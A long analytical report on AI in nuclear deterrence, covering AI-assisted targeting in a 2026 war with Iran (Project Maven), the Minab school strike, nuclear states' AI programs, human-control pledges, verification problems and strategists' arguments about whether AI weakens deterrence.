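Israel may have overcounted the launchers it destroyed. It claimed 300, and in March 2026 analysts thought Iran might have 100 to 200 left, which would mean Iran started the war with 400 to 500. In May, US intelligence estimated that Iran had lost 25 to 30 per cent of its launchers, which would be only 100 to 150. Unless Iran repaired or replaced many of them, Israel's claim was two to three times too high. Decoys and repeated strikes on the same vehicle could both have inflated the count.

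The most important change since 1991 is probably that an armed drone can wait above a likely hiding place and strike within minutes. A fighter has to leave to refuel, and a launcher can drive away before another fighter arrives. The attackers also knew where many of the Iranian launchers would emerge from their tunnels. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) notes that camouflaged launchers dispersed in the field have historically survived well even when the enemy controlled the air. Nobody outside Iran knows how many of its launchers were in the field rather than in tunnels when the attacks began, so the campaigns cannot show how well the new methods work against a fully dispersed force.

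### How Project Maven produces target lists

The clearest use of machine learning in the 2026 war was choosing targets. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the current system. Maven collects data from drones, satellites, radars, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, the US command responsible for the Middle East was using 179 data sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and people check the labels. The software shows the results and the positions of friendly forces on one map. When an officer selects a target, another algorithm uses factors such as distance, time and fuel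 to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The officer can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the system was combined with Anthropic's language model Claude in late 2024. Officers could then ask for lists of a particular kind of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic over its refusal to allow some military uses and has turned to other companies.

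Estimates of the time saved vary enormously:

| Comparison | Implied gain |
|---|---|
| About 20 people in exercises in 2023–24 matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war | 100-fold |
| An official credited image recognition with a tenfold gain in speed and language models with a further fivefold gain | 50-fold |
| Palantir's technology chief said one person did in two weeks what took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 | 650- to 1,300-fold |

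The first comparison comes from an outside assessment, but it compares an exercise with a real war, in which the enemy hides and the data are messier. The second comes from an anonymous official. The third, reported by Rudaw, comes from the company that sells the software. None of them measures accuracy, and Maven was well behind human analysts in the Pentagon's earlier figures. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how the system performed in Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

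The pace of the bombing is consistent with a large gain in targeting speed. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Rudaw cites a report that Maven can now process 5,000 targets a day, up from fewer than 100 before it used AI. If so, it could handle about 15 times as many targets as US forces were striking, and the limit was now the supply of aircraft, weapons and people to check the list, rather than the speed of the software.

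Faster targeting also did not solve the problem of hidden launchers. Many of the 13,000 targets were command posts, air defences and factories, most of which do not move. Iran kept most of its launchers, if the May estimate is right. Maven can process a sighting quickly, but only after a sensor has detected the launcher. Pierson adds that targeting requires more precise identification than ordinary analysis, because the exact type of vehicle in an image may matter.

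### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war in Iran, a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary US military assessment, intelligence maps had not been updated to show that the building was now a school, and it had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

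Both explanations could be partly right. A model can process an outdated record correctly and still produce a terrible result. The people checking the list are supposed to catch such errors, but a faster system gives them more to check, and a human in the loop is a weak safeguard if that person has no time to look for newer information. If a cell of 20 people were split across two 12-hour shifts, they could spend an average of about 14 minutes on each target at 1,000 targets a day, but less than three minutes at 5,000. The actual number of reviewers in the Iran war is not public, and planners probably prepared many of the first day's targets months in advance.

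### Commercial images labelled by AI

Iran appears to have benefited from similar technology. In April 2026, US defence intelligence officials said that Iran was using satellite images published by MizarVision, a partly state-owned Chinese company, to plan missile and drone strikes. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* describes pictures of US bases in which software had labelled aircraft, shelters, fuel depots and radars. Some of the published material also revealed parts of the region's missile defences.

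A country without advanced spy satellites could therefore get a basic target list from a company's public posts. The labels mainly save time, since a trained analyst could find the same aircraft in the same pictures. No public evidence links a particular Iranian hit to a particular image. Army Recognition argues that the software could also be used to work out a base's routine from a series of pictures, which would help with timing an attack.

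Among nuclear forces, bombers on airfields and submarines in port are the most exposed to this kind of publication. A mobile launcher can leave before anyone posts the picture, though images of its empty base could still alarm an opponent.

### Lessons for nuclear-armed opponents

Several of the conditions that helped the attackers in Iran would be missing against Russia or China. Israeli and American drones could circle over Iran because its air defences had failed, and the attackers did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. They did not need to destroy every launcher on the first day, and could assess the results and strike again.

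Time matters because Iranian crews had to keep coming out to fire. Suppose that, on each outing, a launcher has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed before it fires and a 20 per cent chance of being destroyed afterwards:

*chance of surviving n outings = (0.9 × 0.8)ⁿ*

After five outings, only 19 per cent of the launchers would be left. That would be a great success in a conventional war, but 90 per cent of the original launchers would have fired at least one missile, and a nuclear launcher may need to fire only once. These numbers are invented, but the real campaign had the same problem. Hoffmann estimates that Iran fired 600 to 700 ballistic missiles in the first six days of the 2026 war. If one in a hundred had carried a nuclear warhead, Iran would have launched six or seven nuclear missiles during a campaign widely seen as going well for the attackers.

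North Korea is a closer match to Iran because it would also struggle to control its airspace. 38 North expects North Korea to respond by building more launchers, decoys and small bunkers, and perhaps by sending its missiles into the field earlier in a crisis. Dispersing them early would avoid the trap at the tunnel exits but, as with China's launchers, might provoke a strike.

The bomber attack is more directly relevant to nuclear forces, because the aircraft were part of Russia's. A state with no nuclear weapons destroyed some of them using drones that cost less than a laptop. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that Russia's restraint shows that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war. One case is weak evidence for such a general rule. Russia still had all its missiles and submarines, so it had no reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate. A country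 with a few dozen warheads at two or three bases might react very differently to the same attack, particularly if it could not tell whether more attacks would follow.

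## What nuclear-armed states have adopted and ruled out

Public documents show nuclear-armed states using machine learning mainly for maintenance, production and data analysis. Several governments have promised that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Most of these promises do not cover the warning systems and analysis that a leader would rely on when deciding.

### The public record by function

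An official statement about AI may describe software in daily use or just an idea in a research paper, so the table separates four stages. "Fielded" means a military or weapons laboratory is using the software, and "funded" means a government is paying for the work. "Requested" means a government has asked companies for proposals, and "discussed" means officials or researchers have only described a possible use. Many of the entries come from *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a SIPRI survey of official papers, technical journals and press reports.

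| Function | Country | Use | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | United States | Combining sensor data to identify space and missile threats | Requested, September 2026 |
| Warning | China | Predicting the paths of hypersonic glide vehicles | Discussed, in reported research |
| Maintenance | United States | One interface for scattered Minuteman III records | Requested, August 2026 |
| Maintenance | United States | Supply-chain analysis for intercontinental missiles | Funded, $31 million |
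| Production | India | Manufacture of Agni and Prithvi missiles | Fielded, according to a laboratory director |
| Planning | United States | Interpreting large data streams at Strategic Command | Fielded, according to its commander |
| Planning | China | Military experiments with commercial language models | Funded, as research |
| Communications | United States | Protecting NC3 networks from intruders | Under way, exact stage unclear |
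| Communications | United States | Radio receivers, satellite terminals and conference calls | Discussed |
| Delivery | China | Guidance of missiles and glide vehicles | Discussed |

None of the fielded or funded uses involves launching a weapon. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in connection with the Trident II missile, which American submarines carry, and noted that the Minuteman III does not learn or adapt as an AI system would. Both missiles use older navigation methods.

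### Warning and missile identification

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked companies for software that would merge data from many sensors into a constantly updated picture of missile and space threats. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the unit wants the software to be fast enough to guide operations and admitted that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". The request is good evidence that the Pentagon is dissatisfied with its present tools, but it does not show that anyone can build better ones.

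Closely spaced objects are a problem for missile defence because a long-range missile usually releases its last rocket stage, loose fragments and perhaps decoys along with the warhead. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon weighing a few kilograms and a warhead weighing several hundred follow the same path at the same speed. Radars and infrared sensors have to look for other differences, such as how an object wobbles or how quickly it cools. The attacker can hide many of these differences by putting the warhead inside a balloon too. Air resistance eventually separates the light objects from the heavy ones, but only in about the last minute of flight, which is too late for interceptors that work in space.

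A learned classifier could compare long sequences of radar and infrared measurements and find combinations of small differences that no engineer would think to write a rule for. Suppose a defender sees ten similar objects, one of which is a warhead, and can fire at three of them with interceptors that each hit 90 per cent of the time. If the defender chooses at random, it has a 27 per cent chance of destroying the warhead. If a classifier puts the warhead among its top three candidates 80 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 72 per cent. The chance of stopping ten such warheads would still be only about 4 per cent, assuming the failures were independent.

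These rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. As with decoy launchers, the defender may not see an opponent's best decoys before a war, so a classifier trained on American test targets might discard the real warhead with high confidence. The defender would have only minutes to notice the mistake.

In China, researchers at the air force's Early Warning Academy have reportedly worked on predicting where a hypersonic glide vehicle will go. China's use of AI on satellites is further along. Saalman cites reports that the Jilin-1 satellite identified small objects with 95 per cent precision after China equipped it with AI in 2022, and that another satellite used AI to track an American aircraft carrier that year. The precision figure doesn't measure what share of the objects present the satellite found, and an aircraft carrier is far easier to see than a mobile launcher.

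### Maintenance, planning and communications

The US Air Force is interested in AI for the Minuteman III because the missile is old. It entered service in 1970, and delays to its replacement, the Sentinel, may keep it in use until 2050. According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*, the Minuteman III's records are spread over about 60 unconnected systems, including local hard drives, and earlier attempts to combine them failed. In August 2026 the Air Force was looking for an AI agent that could collect design drawings, maintenance records and other data in a single interface.

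The first phase would cover only unclassified but controlled information, though the Air Force might later add secret material. The notice describes no role for the agent in launching missiles. Separately, the Pentagon awarded a $31 million contract to Air, a company formerly called Govini, for work on the missiles' suppliers. It is unclear how much of that work will depend on machine learning.

Maintenance seems a sensible place to start, because a technician can usually check a wrong answer about a spare part against the part itself. The main new risk may be to secrecy, because if the Air Force gathers its records behind one interface, a spy would have one place to attack instead of 60.

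The weapons laboratories have adopted machine learning faster. Saalman reports that OpenAI agreed in early 2025 to supply its models to as many as 15,000 researchers at the American national laboratories and to help install one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Some of the work concerns securing nuclear weapons and materials. Saalman also lists drones that inspect the outside of B-52 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles.

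Officials and outside experts give different accounts of how important AI has become to nuclear planning. The head of Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Three months later, Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, which they see as concentrated on intelligence, conventional planning and office work.

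Both statements could be accurate. The commander was talking about analysing large amounts of data, which a headquarters can do without changing the equipment that carries launch orders. He also linked his statement to a Pentagon campaign for an "AI-first" workforce, which gave him a reason to emphasise how much his command uses AI. In March 2025 his predecessor told the Senate only that there were "opportunities" to bring AI into nuclear systems and that the command needed more data scientists. The change in language within a year suggests growing use, but neither official named the programs or described what they do.

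Interest in AI for nuclear communications also exceeds the evidence of its use. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center has listed possible uses in radio receivers, satellite terminals and the conferencing system that connects the President to military leaders. Scharre and Depp report progress only in protecting NC3 from cyberattack. Cyber defense is probably the safest of these uses, provided the software can warn operators about an intruder but cannot block a valid order.

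### What China and India disclose

For China and India, Saalman had to rely mostly on contracts, technical articles and news reports. Chinese military researchers have tested an experimental system on two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to improve its predictions of human opponents. The Chinese military also reportedly uses DeepSeek's models for non-combat work. None of this shows that a language model advises the officers in charge of nuclear weapons.

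The evidence that missiles already use AI is weaker than it first appears. In her summary, Saalman lists the DF-26, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, among the Chinese systems that have integrated AI-related functions, but in her main text she says only that AI "would" improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships. She also describes some glide vehicles as good candidates for AI, which is a reasonable inference about what engineers might want but not evidence that they have built it.

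The head of an Indian government missile laboratory said in February 2025 that the laboratory was using AI to streamline production of several missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. The Indian government has otherwise published almost nothing about nuclear uses of AI. A 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian officials refused to discuss the subject with Saalman. India's Rafale fighters can carry nuclear weapons and have a camera pod with an AI processor, but processing reconnaissance pictures faster does not necessarily affect the aircraft's nuclear role.

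Saalman's survey does not cover the other nuclear-armed states, and most of them publish even less than the states it does cover. Their silence is weak evidence of whether they have adopted machine learning, because a government might hide a dangerous system, a useful one or the lack of any system.

### Perimeter

The best-known case of nuclear automation is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s, long before modern machine learning. It was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Soviet planners feared that American missiles could reach Moscow before anyone there gave an order.

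Accounts of the system agree on the broad sequence. Leaders would first switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes and ground tremors, and the system would check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it could not, Horowitz writes, launch authority would pass to local commanders. Rockets would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order by radio to missile crews.

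Sources disagree about how much the Soviet Union's Perimeter launch system relied on people. Most describe a small group of officers in a bunker who had to approve the launch of the command rockets. Some former Soviet officials described a more automatic design, and others said the leadership had considered one and rejected it. It is also uncertain whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it existed and was on duty, but outsiders do not know how it works today.

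Perimeter was dangerous even without a neural network, because it used fixed rules, and a rule that combined ground tremors with lost communications could have registered an earthquake and a power failure as an attack. Machine learning might reduce such errors, but there are no real nuclear attacks to train it on. The American system is automated at a later stage, and a person has to start the process before equipment sends the President's order to the forces.

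North Korea has come closest to announcing an automatic response. A 2022 law calls for an immediate, automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not mention computers, so "automatically" may mean that officers already have orders to fire.

### Poseidon and the B-21

Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that Russia designed to cross an ocean and destroy a coastal target. President Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it under nuclear power. Russia has built a submarine, the *Belgorod*, to carry it, but outsiders do not know whether any armed Poseidons are in service. Estimates of its top speed range from about 100 to 185 kilometres per hour, and it would be loud at either speed.

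Ballistic missiles have no crew either, and nobody can recall them after launch, but Poseidon's journey would take much longer. At its estimated speeds, a 10,000-kilometre trip would take about two to four days. A war might end in that time, and a radio message cancelling the attack might not reach the vehicle deep below the surface.

Russia has not disclosed how Poseidon steers. It could follow a planned route with motion sensors, a map of the seabed and ordinary software. It might need machine learning to recognise and avoid defenders, but no public evidence shows that it can do this. North Korea says it has tested a smaller nuclear-armed underwater drone, the Haeil, and has published even less about how it works.

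The US Air Force designed its new B-21 bomber so that it could eventually fly without a crew, but it plans to keep people aboard for nuclear missions. In 2016 the general in charge of its bombers told Congress that he wanted a pilot in the loop, particularly because the aircraft would carry nuclear weapons.

A crew can notice that an order makes no sense and turn back even if the aircraft's computers would continue. A bomber can also take off during a crisis and return if the warning proves false. But this protection ends when the crew releases a weapon. The B-21 will carry a nuclear cruise missile that flies to its target with no one aboard, so the decision to keep a crew on the bomber leaves people in control of only part of the attack.

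### The wording of the pledges

The main commitments on human control use similar language but cover different things.

| Date | Government or body | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions |
| 2022 | United States, United Kingdom and France | "Human control and involvement" for actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
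| November 2024 | United States and China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| November 2025 | China | "Relevant weapons systems" under "human control" |
| June 2026 | US Senate committee (draft law) | No AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" |

The two texts from 2022 are the broadest, because "informing" a decision could include warning of an attack and drafting options. They require a person to be involved in those tasks but do not limit how much software may do. They also apply only to "critical" actions and let governments decide which actions those are. The understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

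These commitments still leave room for software to influence a launch decision. Suppose software sorts 1,000 intelligence reports during a crisis and passes 20 to the President's advisers. The President reads their summary and orders a launch. This satisfies the US–Chinese understanding because a person made the decision, although nobody may have read the other 980 reports. The 2022 texts might require an officer to review the 20, but automation bias could lead that officer to accept the selection without looking for what is missing. Project Maven in Iran raised a similar problem, since people approved targets that software had helped to choose.

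Some of the commitments may also be weakening. China's 2025 white paper on arms control went back to general language about weapons and dropped the explicit reference to nuclear use. The Trump administration did not publish a nuclear posture review in 2025 to confirm or replace the 2022 review. Saalman notes that the administration has not explicitly dropped the earlier policy, and the head of US Strategic Command repeated the "in the loop" wording to the Senate in March 2025.

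The United States, Britain, France and China have made pledges that specifically mention nuclear weapons. Russia, India and Pakistan have made looser statements, some of which concern weapons in general. India, for example, told a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in 2025 that human judgement and oversight were essential, but it did not mention its nuclear forces. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have therefore agreed on a principle, but they have no common rule. "Human control" has no agreed definition, and the Pentagon avoids the term for conventional weapons, preferring "appropriate levels of human judgment".

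### Law and international texts

American law has so far added little to these pledges. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions. This statement of policy gives officials direction but sets no technical standards or penalties.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with a stricter rule, which would ban AI from the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee did not include a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier. The draft would therefore still allow AI to choose or rank the targets in a war plan, but not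 to decide to carry it out.

The draft also contains general rules for military AI that could matter more in practice. Operators would have to be able to interrupt a system. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how systems selected targets and a database of failures and near misses. Its testing office would check that systems work against opponents who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

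The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in its text of 8 December. The two chambers had yet to agree on a final law, so the Senate committee's ban was not in force. A ban in law would be harder for a president to drop than a sentence in a policy review, but it would bind only the United States.

International texts have drawn more support from countries without nuclear weapons. A 2024 declaration from a summit on military AI emphasises human control over nuclear use. Sixty-three countries endorsed it, but China and India did not. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems without American or Russian support. A year later, the countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons held a conference and asked nuclear-armed states to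 keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

Campaigners said the conference had still influenced the nuclear powers, citing a British inquiry into the veterans of nuclear tests and a French law on compensation for test victims. Neither concerns AI. These texts might help establish a norm over time, but they do not oblige any nuclear-armed state to change its systems.

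### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, argues that human control is too narrow a test. In its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams proposes that every nuclear-armed state carry out regular, independent fail-safe reviews of its nuclear systems. A fail-safe review looks for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. It covers both the weapons and the systems that support nuclear forces.

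The United States carried out a review of this kind in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Such reviews can find weaknesses that a promise of human control would not reveal. For example, a Pentagon review found a possible way into a naval radio network, a weakness that had nothing to do with who was allowed to order a launch.

Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that engineers can test a system well enough to know how it will behave. She points out that few people understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations. A useful review would probably have to trace each item on a leader's screen back to its original sensor or report, and identify every step at which software removed or rewrote something. Reviewers could then feed the system false data or withhold data to see whether anyone noticed.

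Such a review would quickly become outdated. If a supplier updated a model every month, a review every five years would examine one version in 60. A government could reduce this problem by freezing the software between reviews, but it would then miss improvements, including fixes for newly discovered security flaws. It could also repeat a smaller set of tests after each update. The reviewers would still have to be independent enough to report bad results, which may be difficult when almost everything they examine is secret.

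### Why software promises are hard to verify

A fail-safe review could reassure a government about its own systems, but it would do much less to reassure an opponent. Under past arms control treaties, inspectors could count missiles and compare the numbers with satellite images. Software has no visible size or location. A government could show inspectors a launch procedure that required two officers, then replace it after they left.

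Cryptography can solve part of this problem. Inspectors could calculate a hash of an approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If they later calculated the same hash from the program on a computer, they could be confident it was the approved version. But they would need access to that computer, and the hash could not prove that the government had no second computer running something else.

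Machine learning also makes inspection harder, because even inspectors who had every weight in a neural network could not work out how it would respond to every possible input. They might approve a warning program that passed all their tests but failed during an unusual attack. Giving foreign inspectors the weights would also be dangerous, because the weights could help an opponent fool or disable the system.

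Physical arrangements are easier to check. A government could show that an officer has to turn a key to complete a launch circuit, or that no cable connects its analysis computers to its launch equipment. Inspectors could confirm this at the sites they visited, though not at a hidden one, and they would learn nothing about the advice that led the officer to turn the key.

Horowitz suggests measures that depend less on inspection. Governments could discuss how they use AI and agree on human involvement in early warning. They could also set up an arrangement for incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. This would give officials a regular way to share information about military systems that use machine learning, making them less likely to mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Each side would have reason to explain incidents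 honestly, because an accidental war would harm both. But a government could still use the arrangement to pass off a deliberate act as an accident.

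## Arguments about whether these capabilities weaken deterrence

A government that keeps all its promises about human control of nuclear weapons could still become more likely to use them if it stopped believing that enough would survive an attack. Strategists disagree about whether AI will have this effect. Some expect better sensors to cause it, and others expect fear or the pace of war to do so. Edward Geist of RAND, an American research organisation, thinks AI may help the side hiding its weapons more than the side searching for them.

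### Better sensing and doubts about retaliation

The best-known argument runs as follows:

- Mobile missiles and submarines survive mainly because an attacker cannot find them.
- AI will find many more of them by combining data from more sensors than people can analyse.
- A state that fears losing its weapons will disperse them, build more or adopt launch on warning.
- AI therefore makes nuclear war more likely, even if no government is planning a surprise attack.

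*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) names several people who hold some version of the view that these capabilities weaken deterrence. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, thinks widespread sensors and big data analysis are already making retaliatory forces vulnerable. James Johnson thinks AI could make mobile weapons faster and cheaper to find, and that an attacker might not need nuclear weapons to destroy them. Lieber, Press and Bracken make related arguments.

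Calculations and recognition tests mainly concern the premise that AI will find nuclear weapons. Their support for it is strongest for a small country such as North Korea, weaker for Russia and China, and weakest for quiet submarines in the open ocean.

Lin's main objection is that the defender will respond. The defender knows its own forces better than an attacker does and can test countermeasures in simulated attacks, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what it will face. States responded to missile defences by putting several warheads and decoys on each missile, and bomber crews responded to radar by flying low and jamming it.

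Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made a similar case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. They noted that many countermeasures are cheap, such as hanging netting over roads or driving launchers faster. But Winter-Levy added that faster driving causes more accidents, and that a government that fears an attack on its command network may let lower-ranking officers order a launch. These points weaken the premise that AI will find the weapons but support the premise that states will react dangerously.

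How good sensors must be to weaken deterrence is partly a political question. If a state has 300 warheads, an attack that destroys 90 per cent of them leaves 30, and one that destroys 99 per cent leaves three. Winter-Levy says most academics think that even the reduced retaliation after a successful attack would be devastating enough to deter one. US policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If that view is right, an opponent has reason to fear sensors that are far from perfect.

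### Fear of a capability that may not work

A second argument is that a government that wrongly believes a rival's sensors work could build up its forces or adopt a launch-on-warning policy, just as it could if the sensors did work. Governments act on what they believe a rival can do, cannot inspect the rival's software, and tend to plan for the worst when their deterrent is at stake.

RAND published an early version of this argument in 2018, in Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, after workshops with nuclear, AI, government and industry experts. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), RAND warned that even a modest improvement in combining data on missile positions could lead the threatened country to reconsider how many weapons it needs, or even whether to strike first.

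Fear of a rival's secret capabilities could feed an arms race. In a hypothetical example, a state has 100 mobile launchers and wants at least 20 to survive an attack. It thinks its rival could probably destroy half of them, but sees a 10 per cent chance that secret software would let the rival destroy 99 per cent. For 20 to survive in the worse case, it would need 2,000 launchers. If the software did not exist, 1,000 of those would survive, and the rival would face a force 20 times as large as before.

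In the 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers, and then in missiles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that AI makes this kind of error easier, because a government can count ships and aircraft but can only guess how well a rival's model would perform in battle.

There is less evidence that beliefs about AI are already changing nuclear forces. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are upgrading their arsenals to address perceived gaps in deterrence. Those gaps could have many causes besides AI, and experts disagree about why China is building more missiles.

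Uncertainty also restrains the attacker. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons, given that nobody could test the system in a real attack first. This is a good reason to doubt that a president would order a disarming strike, but it does not reassure the defender. A defender might raise its alert level over a 10 per cent chance that the system works, even though an attacker would need to be almost certain before using it.

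### Faster conventional war

Horowitz describes a third argument, that because AI lets armed forces fight faster, leaders may fear losing a conventional war, or being killed, before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They may then choose policies that need less time, such as launch on warning or pre-delegation, in which a leader gives lower commanders advance authority to launch.

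Speed could also make the decision itself worse. According to AI Frontiers, people under pressure tend to fixate on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days but had time to reject them.

The pace of the US bombing of Iran in 2026 is good evidence for the premise about speed, but it cannot show how a nuclear-armed government would react, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' main example is hypersonic glide vehicles, which it says depend on AI-enabled guidance. But these weapons would shorten warning times even with ordinary guidance software.

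Horowitz replies that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat and hurried decisions. Losing a conventional war quickly would not necessarily stop a state from retaliating. He makes an exception for command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, because an attack on the conventional forces could also damage nuclear command. AI could also restore some decision time by identifying launches sooner.

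### Geist's argument about deception

Geist thinks AI may help concealment and deception more than detection. He reasons that a search for hidden weapons depends on data the opponent can falsify, that the opponent knows its own forces well enough to do so convincingly, and that AI can automate much of this work.

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, explain how a military could use a generative adversarial network for deception. One neural network produces fakes, another tries to distinguish them from real examples, and each improves by competing with the other. Developers have used the method to make photographs of people who do not exist, and a military could use it to imitate the radar or radio signature of a launcher. It could also combine decoys, false radio traffic and real vehicles into a scene that neither people nor software could interpret. Geist and Blumenthal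 call an automated planner for such deceptions a "fog of war machine".

More sensors would not necessarily solve the attacker's problem. Lin gives two reasons in his review of Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. The first is that some of the data will be false. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of how the opponent is cheating, and more data cannot settle whether that theory is right if they might be false too.

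The other reason is computational complexity, or how quickly a problem becomes harder as it grows. Suppose a satellite photographs ten similar trucks on each of several passes. There are 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in one picture with those in the next. Over five passes there are about 170 million billion billion combinations, and a sixth pass multiplies that by another 3.6 million, so a computer a thousand times faster could not keep up by checking them all. Known methods can quickly find the best match between two pictures, but none is guaranteed to do so in every case for three or more.

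Lin adds that the hardest cases may never arise in practice, and that approximate answers are often good enough. But a disarming strike would need a very good approximation, because a method that is only guaranteed to do half as well as the best possible one could lose track of half the launchers. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist, who calls some of these problems intractable even for extremely advanced AI. The point about false data is probably the stronger part of Geist's case, because it does not depend on how fast computers become.

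The evidence is mixed. Decoys worked well in the 1991 Scud hunt, but Stein, Eker and colleagues used image-generating AI to make a detector better at recognising camouflaged vehicles, so this technology can also help the side that is searching. Geist has not changed his view, however. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report he co-wrote, recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception.

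Better deception would help weapons survive, but it might not make governments feel safer. Geist and Blumenthal expect "a more jittery world", in which states cannot tell how strong their rivals are. Inspections would reassure them less, because either side might suspect the other of staging what inspectors saw. Geist's argument therefore supports the view that fear alone can be dangerous, even though it weakens the case that AI will expose hidden weapons.

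### Horowitz on trust and confidence

Horowitz thinks both the optimists and the pessimists could be right at different times, because the danger depends on how people's beliefs about a system compare with its real performance, and that comparison changes as the technology matures.

| Stage | Beliefs and performance | Main nuclear danger |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | People think the system is better than it is | Officers accept a false warning, or leaders take risks because they trust their surveillance too much |
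| Trust gap | The system has improved, but people trust it too little | Officers ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm |
| Calibration | Beliefs roughly match performance | Smallest, because users understand the system's limits |

Suppose a program classifies 90 per cent of suspicious events correctly but its users think the figure is 99 per cent. They expect one error in every 100 events and get ten. After a serious accident, they may decide the program is right only 80 per cent of the time, and still believe this after engineers have raised the true figure to 95 per cent.

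Horowitz illustrates the trust gap with the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better designs were ready. He acknowledges that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of exaggerated hopes. A small trust gap might be useful in missile warning because it would encourage officers to check an alarm. An early accident could turn a military against a technology altogether.

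Horowitz also argues that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the less reason it has to accept unreliable AI in exchange for speed or endurance. He thinks this may explain why senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation. Autocratic leaders may have a further motive, because automation reduces the number of soldiers who could refuse an order.

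The public record is consistent with this prediction but is weak evidence for it. Russia's Poseidon and North Korea's law on automatic retaliation both come from states that worry about American attack, but both states are also autocracies, so these cases cannot separate the effect of insecurity from that of regime type. Neither Poseidon nor the law is known to involve machine learning. With only nine nuclear-armed states, a firm conclusion may never be possible.

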